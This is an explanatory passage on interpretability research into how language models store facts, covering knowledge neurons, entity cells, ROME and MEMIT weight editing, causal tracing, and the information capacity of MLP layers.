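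Setting the plural neuron to zero made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including plural words that were not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the rule of grammar. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the knowledge neurons, and a similarly small number of neurons accounted for each pattern.

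Suppressing the neurons also changed few answers, making BERT prefer the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Their evidence also includes edits made with the method of Meng and colleagues. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

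The method in these experiments finds a few influential neurons for "those" as readily as for "Dublin", so finding such neurons for a fact doesn't show that facts have a special kind of storage. MLP layers may still store facts, since the same layers could hold both facts and grammar. The small effects don't rule out storage either, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

The capital test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reversal curse often affects facts learned in ordinary training too. If a model knows a fact only when it can recall it in both directions, then much of what models learn in training isn't knowledge either, wherever it is stored.

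### An attempt to trace the lookup

In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out the whole computation for one kind of fact, rather than scoring neurons. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model got right. A first or last name alone usually doesn't determine the sport, because the model has to link "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" to basketball without concluding that any Michael Duncan plays it too.

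They established the outline fairly well. Attention in layers 0 and 1 (counting from 0) combines the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport, and attention heads in later layers move the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a probe built from the weights of the main head, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Reading the sport straight after layer 6 still gave 85% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing.

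This left five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that do most of the lookup. The team tested two explanations of how these layers do it.

On the simpler account, each neuron detects certain full names by itself and writes everything the model knows about those people. A single neuron can do this. If one reading is 1 when the first name is Michael and another is 1 when the surname is Jordan, then

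$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. To save neurons, each one could respond to several athletes and each athlete could activate several neurons, so that only the correct facts add up. The account makes three predictions, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should work side by side, without using each other's results. But accuracy dropped when Google DeepMind's team replaced what one layer passes to another with an average.
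- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two that were both years.
- The neurons that write the sport should be the ones that combine the names.

To test the last prediction, the team measured how strongly a neuron responds to a combination of names. They took its activation for "Michael Jordan", subtracted its average activations for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and added its average for people with neither name. The result is 0 if a neuron simply adds up evidence from the two names, while for the neuron in the formula it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the median case, the neurons that wrote out the sport produced only about 23% of the combined effect on it. The rest depended on combinations that earlier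 neurons had already detected. The team thought this measurement was sound but warned against relying on it heavily because it involved many subjective choices.

On the other account, called "hash and lookup", the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, and later layers match the codes to facts. If the scrambling didn't depend on the facts the model has stored, a probe couldn't read the sport from the residual stream until the lookup began, and its accuracy would then jump. Instead, the probe was right about 50% of the time before layer 2 and improved fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. These results don't rule out a weaker version, in which the early layers scramble names and also begin the lookup. The MLP layers did break up the sum of first name and surname much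 more than layers with randomised weights did, but the team found this version extremely hard to falsify.

One neuron in layer 5 does have a fairly clear role. It is more active on a randomly chosen baseball player than on a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, the neuron is polysemantic and also responds to "External" in the heading "External Links".

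The Google DeepMind researchers stopped there, partly because they came to doubt that there was more to find. They argue that a network that learns a general rule may compute meaningful intermediate steps, such as the edges in a picture, but no rule leads from "Tim Duncan" to basketball, so the intermediate steps need not mean anything. You can always describe a neuron as a table of its activations, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the layers as a sum of such tables that happens to give the right answers. This description is exact but no simpler than a list of the athletes.

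This explains why a neuron-level account might not exist, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one. Names give some clues to the sport, so the task isn't pure memorisation. With 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons, many different accounts could fit the data.

### Entity cells

A neuron might be tied to a person or place even if no neuron is tied to a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons, which they call entity cells, in seven models. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that the brain might have a single cell for recognising your grandmother.

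For each of 200 entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They measured each activation, *z*, in standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by a stability score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. One with values of 2 and 20 has the same mean but scores only about 13. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for that entity. The researchers used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can also score highly because its two values happen to be nearly equal. Qwen2.5-7B has over half a million neurons, so some coincidences are likely.

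The ranking covered all 28 layers of this model, but 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. Chance alone would not produce this concentration, and it fits the evidence that early MLP layers add information about the subject of a prompt.

To test what the cells do, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors as low as −3. For Barack Obama's cell, this reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test of selective loss. The intervention is harsher than ordinary ablation, because a negative multiplier makes the cell write the opposite of its usual output. A drop in the score therefore shows that reversing the cell's output can disrupt recall, but not that recall normally fails without the cell.

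The opposite test gave a more striking result. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the model an average entity's activations at that position. They then set a single cell to the value it has for a particular entity, such as Obama, or amplified that value. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, activating the right entity's cell recovered 63.3% of the answers. Activating another entity's cell recovered 1.8%, as did the average activations alone. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose how much to amplify the cell separately for each entity, from 1 to 200 times. Still, the model would be unlikely to get so many spouses and birthplaces right by luck if the cell didn't lead it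 to treat X as the right entity.

The cells seem to respond to more than spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" shared a top cell, "Paris" had the same top cell in several scripts, and "FBI" shared one with its full name. However, some different entities also share a cell, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activations at that word. At least some entity cells may therefore be closer to word detectors than to entity detectors.

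The results are much weaker in other model families. An entity passes the injection test in this table if activating up to five of its cells brings the right answer's probability to at least 30% of its usual level and clearly above the controls.

| Model | Passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Also passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
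| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

An instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, but results for the newer Qwen3-8B were mixed. All 200 entities were popular, mostly countries, cities, celebrities and well-known films. If common features get their own neurons while rarer ones share neurons, you would expect to find entity cells for Obama and Paris even if a minor baseball player has none.

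This may partly explain why *Fact Finding* reported nothing similar. If Pythia had a cell for Michael Jordan in layers 2 to 6, it should have mattered for all nine facts about him. But he is as famous as most of Yona and colleagues' entities, so the difference between models is probably part of the explanation too.

### Routing in GPT-2's last layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that knowledge neurons route information and don't store it. The argument rests on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, where Balogh describes 27 of the 3,072 neurons as a readable "routing program" and the rest as too entangled to interpret individually. Seven of the 27 are active on most tokens, and the number active at once predicts what the layer does. The layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points on average when none of the seven is active, and lowers it by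 2.0 points when all of them are.

The other 20 push towards common words such as "the", suppress wrong candidates, or detect boundaries between clauses and paragraphs. The word "program" somewhat overstates this, since Balogh acknowledges that the description isn't causal. Zeroing the neuron that best indicates which "path" is active changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and zeroing all 20 raises it by 2.1%.

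Balogh tested the knowledge-neuron method by applying it to this layer on 20 factual prompts and taking the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the 27. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although neurons that stored a particular answer, such as Paris or Jupiter, ought to differ between prompts. Zeroing the top 20 also *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average.

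That last result is puzzling because removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. The neurons may interact when all 20 are removed, or the ranking may have included large negative scores. Either way, the result shows that a neuron with a high score can make the answer less likely.

This result doesn't justify a conclusion about MLP layers in general. Attention has usually brought the answer to the final position by the last layer, so the last layer's MLP might have little left to look up even if earlier MLP layers stored every fact. Balogh makes much the same point to reconcile the results with evidence that middle layers promote correct attributes. BERT also works differently from GPT-2, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

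Balogh reports no similar structure in the other 11 layers of GPT-2 small and predicts that larger models will have it only in their last layer, but hasn't tested this prediction. The evidence from GPT-2 small is also weak, because the automatic search missed the known group in the last layer and so could have missed others. Some of the 27 neurons in that layer are active on almost exactly the same tokens, with an overlap of 0.998 out of 1, but the search found an overlap of only 0.123 there. In the other layers it found at most 0.384.

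### Storing, giving access, or affecting

"This neuron matters for the fact that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German" could mean that the neuron stores the fact, that it gives the model access to Merkel, or only that it affects the answer. These claims predict different results when you remove the neuron:

| If the neuron... | Merkel's mother tongue | Merkel's profession | Bill Gates's mother tongue |
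|---|---|---|---|
| stores the fact | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| gives access to Merkel | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| affects answers about languages | Changed | Kept | Changed |

The best entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B fit the middle row, though most tests used only two questions per entity. The plural neuron in BERT and the recurring neurons in GPT-2's last layer fit the bottom row, with grammar or common words in place of languages. Dai and colleagues' neurons come closest to the top row, since they overlap little between relations. But neurons that store a fact should also stay the same when the fact is rephrased, and in Llama 3 8B the neurons for most facts change with the wording.

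Even a perfect match with the top row wouldn't prove that the neurons store the fact. In *From Observation to Intervention*, a comparison of memory research in brains and language models, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons with a strong causal effect may just be an important step in a distributed process. If recalling a fact takes several steps, as Hochman and colleagues found, disrupting any necessary step makes recall fail.

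Researchers can also check whether the information was already in the neuron's input. The key vector of Pythia's baseball neuron overlaps with the direction that promotes "baseball", so the neuron partly amplifies an answer that earlier layers have already computed. With that overlap removed, the neuron still ranked players correctly 83% of the time. It may therefore do some of the lookup itself, but it could also be picking up the sport from a direction that wasn't removed.

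## What does editing MLP weights show about where facts are stored?

If an MLP layer stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then changing the right weights in that layer should make the model say it is in Rome. Meng and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes one new fact into one MLP layer. The edits worked, and on average they worked best near the layers that causal tracing had identified as likely places where facts are stored. But later work found that edits succeed almost as well in layers where tracing finds little, so a successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems that the edited layer stores the fact.

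### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats an MLP layer's whole output matrix, written *W* here, as a map from keys to values. It applies this reading at the last token of the subject, where the key is the vector of neuron activations and the value is the layer's output.

To get the key *k* for "Eiffel Tower", Meng and colleagues put about 50 short random texts before the name and average the activations. To get the target value *v*, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.

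The remaining step is to change *W* so that it maps *k* to *v* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the keys the layer already handles and the columns of *V* their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left *W* with the least possible squared error on these pairs, which means that

$$W K K^{T} = V K^{T}$$

They want a new matrix *W′* that also has the least squared error on the old pairs, but subject to the condition *W′k* = *v*. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector *Λ*, gives

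$$W' K K^{T} = V K^{T} + \Lambda k^{T}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *V*. With *C* = *KK*ᵀ, what is left is (*W′* − *W*)*C* = *Λk*ᵀ, so *W′* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ. The condition *W′k* = *v* then fixes *Λ*, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

The column *v* − *Wk* is the correction, the difference between the output we want and the layer's current output. The row (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ determines how much of the correction each input receives, and the denominator scales the row so that *k* receives the full correction. "Rank-one" means that the change is a single column times a single row. This product usually alters every weight in the matrix, so the change is not confined to a few neurons.

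Nobody has a list of the keys a model already uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

### Why an edit affects other facts

For any other key *q*, the formula gives

$$W'q = Wq + s\,(v - Wk), \qquad s = \frac{k^{T}C^{-1}q}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

so *q* receives a share *s* of the same correction. Here is a case with two neurons and *C* equal to the identity matrix. As before, the first output number is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". Let *W* have rows (3, 2) and (0, 1), and let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0). The layer's output for the tower is (3, 0), and we want (0, 3), so the correction is (−3, 3). The edited matrix has rows (0, 2) and (3, 1).

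| | Key | Share *s* | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Notre-Dame | (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (3.4, 0.8) | (1.6, 2.6) |

The edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't change where it places Notre-Dame, because the two landmarks' keys are orthogonal. The edit also makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, because the Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's.

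In a real model, *C* reduces this damage by making the change smaller in directions that existing keys use heavily. Suppose *k* = (1, 1). If *C* were the identity matrix, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half of the correction. If existing keys use the first neuron more, so that *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, their shares become 0.2 and 0.8. The edit then affects inputs that rely on the first neuron less, and inputs that rely on the second more. This helps only if the sample used to compute *C* represents what the model is used for.

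### The original tests, and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They tested whether the false answer became more likely than the true one, on the original prompt (efficacy) and on rephrased prompts. For specificity, they tested whether the true answer stayed more likely for similar subjects, such as other physicists. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

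| | Efficacy | Rephrased prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME was the only method in the comparison to do well on all three. Its perfect efficacy score is the least informative, because ROME chooses *v* to make the model produce the false answer and then forces the layer to output *v*. Generalising to new phrasings without changing answers about similar subjects is more impressive. The weak result for knowledge neurons also fits the doubts in the previous section about whether those neurons store facts.

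The edited model could also write text consistent with the new fact. After the Curie edit, it described her as "known for inventing the first vaccine". For 50 edits, fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main mathematical difference is that ROME forces the new value exactly, while MEMIT treats old and new pairs alike as targets to fit with the least squared error. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and the columns of *R* are the corrections they need, the change to the matrix is

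$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

The size of *C* now matters because it sets how much weight the old pairs get. In the two-neuron example, with 0.25 on the diagonal of *C*, the tower would get 80% of its correction and end at (0.6, 2.4).

MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each new fact, it first finds a residual stream vector after layer 8 that would make the model produce that fact. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. It recomputes the keys after editing each layer because each edit changes the input to the next.

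After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer on 96.7% of the original prompts and 89.7% of rephrased ones, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, it gave the new answer on 21.0% of the original prompts and 19.6% of rephrased ones, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### What breaks after many edits

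An edit can easily pass a test on unrelated facts, since damage is most likely where keys overlap. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another with ROME and MEMIT, and found that answers about similar subjects got steadily worse with both. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

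Some of the worst damage from editing is to abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this damage to *C*. These editors account for a model's other inputs only through that matrix, which reflects little mathematics or code when it is estimated from an encyclopedia. The researchers tested this explanation with AlphaEdit, a newer method that allows changes only in directions that the sampled keys leave unused. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with *C* estimated from Wikipedia, the model solved 10.9% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. With *C* estimated from text the model itself had generated, it solved 79.9%.

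In a smaller test, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to an OLMo-2 model, whose training data is public. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of that data raised the maths score from 35.2% to 48.5% and a coding score from 14.0% to 23.8%, though the edits themselves became modestly less effective. This matches the formula's prediction that an edit damages whatever the sample leaves out.

However, a better *C* may not be enough. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *SCAN* that the existing editors they tested got steadily worse with more edits. Their method held up after 3,000 successive edits, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a correction to its activations when a prompt seems to concern an edited fact.

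A single edit can also badly damage a model. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues changed the completion of "China is located on the continent of" to "Antarctica", and perplexity rose fiftyfold. Two similar edits did not cause this damage. In the harmful edit, the denominator in ROME's formula and the size of the weight change were both outside their normal range by a factor of about a thousand. This failure occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

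### Consequences and realistic answers

Edited models are much less reliable than people at working out what follows from a changed fact. Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would stop recommending it to visitors to Paris. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME changes a fact in one direction only, so the reverse statement needs its own edit, and the toothache edit that Niu and colleagues studied failed even on "tooth pain". The text about Curie and the vaccine shows that some consequences do come through, but the model invented that plausible detail rather than correctly inferring it.

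Many tests have also made edits look more successful than they are by using teacher forcing. In this procedure, described in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), the evaluator feeds in the prompt together with the correct answer and checks the model's prediction for each token of that answer. Suppose the new answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model would have started with "Rome". Under teacher forcing, the model is still given "Buenos", predicts "Aires", and is scored as getting half the answer right. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) let models generate their own answers instead, success fell for every method, most of all for the weaker ones.

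Long answers are harder to edit in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapted MEMIT to LLaDA, and 92% of edits with one-token answers succeeded but only 27% of those with four-token answers. In Llama 3, an ordinary model of about the same size, success fell only from 98% to 89%. The adapted method had chosen *v* with every blank still empty. Revealing just one correct token broke a third to a half of the longer edits that had worked with all the blanks empty. Choosing *v* with some blanks filled in raised success on four-token answers to 73%. The original edits seem to have been tuned to the state where every blank is empty, whereas you'd expect a stored fact to be available however many blanks were filled.

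### Tracing doesn't predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues also argued that ROME edits facts where the model stores them. When they tried edits at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalised best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing.

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same pattern holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing shows that GPT-J stores one fact around layer 5 and another around layer 17, the first should be easier to edit at layer 5 and the second at layer 17.

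They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to edit each at nine different layers. Their measure of success was the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 1% to 90%, for example, the score is 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

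At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages slightly overstate the case. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for rephrased prompts and similar subjects, in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

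Hase and colleagues also tried to rescue the connection by making the editing task more like tracing. In four new versions of the task, they

- trained the model to give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject,
- made the true answer less likely,
- made the true answer more likely,
- or made the model give the true answer even with noise on the subject.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested several versions of the editing task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, which left plenty of room for causal tracing to improve the prediction, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most in the version of the task that uses the same noisy input as tracing does. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than editing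 the layer that tracing identified.

All of this evidence comes from short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. The 2026 study of diffusion models extends it to a different kind of model. The researchers compared the average tracing effect in each range of layers with the average success of edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one diffusion model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. Two other ways of locating facts in Dream agreed almost perfectly with tracing, so noisy tracing doesn't explain the low figure. The correlation was low because edits to Dream kept working in later layers, where all three methods found little. The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' findings, because it is a correlation between averages, which Meng and colleagues had also compared.

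In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, editing also worked better at a different token from the one where tracing effects peaked. The effects peaked at the first subject token, but editing succeeded 62% of the time there, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

The trace for a single fact may not even be stable. Benz and colleagues used their software, KnowledgeDebugger, to trace the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

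| Prompt | Layer with the strongest trace |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Rephrasing a prompt about the Space Needle moved the trace's peak from layer 18 to layer 14. This is one of a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues note that the traces tended to fall in the same general region. But a fact stored in one layer shouldn't move when someone rewords the prompt.

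### Why edits work in the "wrong" layer

One explanation is that an edit overrides the old fact without removing it. Suppose a late layer adds (3, 0) to the stream, where the first number is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". If an edit makes an earlier layer add (0, 5), "Rome" scores two points higher, but the model's original knowledge is still intact. Hase and colleagues favour something like this, and suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact but only some do. They also see a difficulty with it, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and so it should matter where new information enters the stream.

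An example from Benz and colleagues looks a lot like overriding. The unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the first sign of this answer in the vocabulary projections appears at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored value with another, you'd expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. The trace for this fact pointed to layer 7, and editing there gave similar results.

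Hase and colleagues' other explanation is that tracing finds activations that carry information about the model's answer, while editing finds weights that can change it. The two explanations are compatible, and both would be more likely if the model had redundant paths for the same fact, like those that Hochman and colleagues found.

Some of the old fact may also lie outside the MLP layers. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and found strong effects in roughly the first five attention layers and the middle MLP layers. They argue that editing only MLP weights can leave outdated knowledge behind, and report better results from editing both. These findings are a practical reason to edit attention layers, but they have the same weakness as the ROME evidence when used to show that those layers store facts.

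### From "an edit works here" to "the fact was here"

Wang and Veitch (2025, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*) tested this inference for truthfulness in attention heads rather than facts in MLP layers. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 heads and made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

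They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The best edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads together, but the best edits to random heads often did too. When they edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as the full training, and the probes had rated none of those five heads highly. The chosen heads had seemed better because the earlier editing method was poor.

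Truthfulness may be unusually easy to change from many places, so this doesn't settle the question for facts in MLP layers. But the layer-by-layer results for GPT-J are a similar control. If ROME succeeds at almost every layer, its success at layer 6 is little evidence that the fact was stored there. A simpler reason for doubt is that the answers in CounterFact are false, so ROME always inserts an association that the model presumably never had. It can do this whether or not the true association was in the weights it edits.

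The comparison between tokens is better evidence, because success depends heavily on which token is edited. In DiffuLLaMA, another diffusion model, edits succeeded 96% of the time at the last subject token, 33% at the token just after the subject, and never at the final position. This supports the claim that later layers use what MLP layers write at the last subject token. It also fits the standard account of recall, in which attention reads information from that token, so an edit only needs to put new information there.

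A better test of storage is to remove something from the model and see which facts it loses, as in the neuron experiments in the previous section. One of the four tasks Hase and colleagues tried was making the true answer less likely, and tracing was hardly any better at predicting which layer to edit with this task.

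## How many facts can an MLP layer hold?

An MLP layer's weights can encode only a limited amount of information, which limits how many facts the layer can hold, however it stores them. Researchers have measured how close trained models come to this limit. They have also built MLP layers by hand that come close to it, which shows how thousands of facts could share the same neurons.

### The information limit

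To count facts, you need to define when a layer has stored one. Garcia and colleagues treat a fact as a link between a key and a value. The key is the layer's whole input for a question, such as where the Colosseum is, and the value is a vector that stands for an answer. The layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other value. If the values are the columns of the output matrix, the right token then gets the highest logit.

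Suppose there are *F* facts and each has *V* possible answers. There are then *V*^*F* possible sets of facts. Weights that take up *B* bits can be in at most 2^*B* different states, and each state gives one set of answers. A model that could learn any of the possible sets therefore needs

$$2^B \ge V^F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B \ge F\log_2 V$$

For example, if 1,000 people were each born in one of 200 cities, each birthplace takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits to store, and all of them together take about 7,600 bits. This assumes that no fact helps to predict another. If Anna is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Anna's sibling, so a model that uses this rule needs to store only one of the two facts.

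### Measured capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun at random, so these facts contain 47.6 bits of information per person. With a million people, storing which of the 160 million possible names were used takes about 7.3 more bits per person, for a total of about 55 million bits.

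They used a model's prediction error on the names and attributes, ignoring the wording of the sentences, to calculate how much of this it had learned. After training that presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 27 million parameters to hold the million biographies. With 100 presentations, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After some fine-tuning, the models could also use what they had learned to answer questions, so they had not just memorised sentences.

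Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.5 bits per parameter, by measuring something simpler. They trained models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a model predicts the tokens, the fewer bits are needed to encode the string. If a string needs only 200 bits, the model has memorised the other 504. The strings contain no language to learn, and any improvement on guessing counts, whether or not a question could retrieve the memorised information. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

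*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this link between facts and parameters to estimate the size of models from what they know.

These figures are for whole models, and the facts need not be in the MLP layers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, gave every entity its own token and looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. The smallest one that learned 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits, had only 4,617 parameters outside the table of token vectors. Those parameters would have to hold about 150 bits each, which is impossible with 32-bit numbers, so most of the information must be in the table. With the table's roughly 316,000 parameters included, the figure is 2.2 bits per parameter.

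Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with smaller MLP layers or none at all. With 1,000 presentations of each fact, both kinds still held about 2 bits per parameter. With 100, shrinking the MLP layers by a factor of four made almost no difference, but removing them reduced the bits per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. A model without MLP layers has fewer parameters, so it holds fewer facts in total. The result shows that the rest of a transformer can store facts efficiently when there are no MLP layers, but it doesn't show where a model with MLP layers stores them.

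The type of MLP had a modest effect on capacity. Gated MLPs stored as much as plain ones after long training but up to 1.3 times less after 100 presentations, apparently because they are harder to train. Models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary ones, although they used just 8.8% of their parameters on each token.

### Why one neuron per fact is wasteful

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a plain neuron has 8,192 weights, half for reading from the stream and half for writing to it. Specifying one answer out of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits. At 2 bits per weight, the neuron's weights could hold about 1,000 such answers, so storing a single fact in them would leave nearly all of their capacity unused.

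The alternative is to store the facts on top of each other. The simplest way is the sum of values times keys described earlier:

$$M = \sum_t v_t k_t^{T}$$

If the keys have length one, looking up fact *i* gives

$$M k_i = \underbrace{v_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t\neq i} v_t\,(k_t\cdot k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

The matrix can hold only *d* facts if the keys are at right angles, which prevents cross-talk. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that it can hold many more if the keys and values are random.

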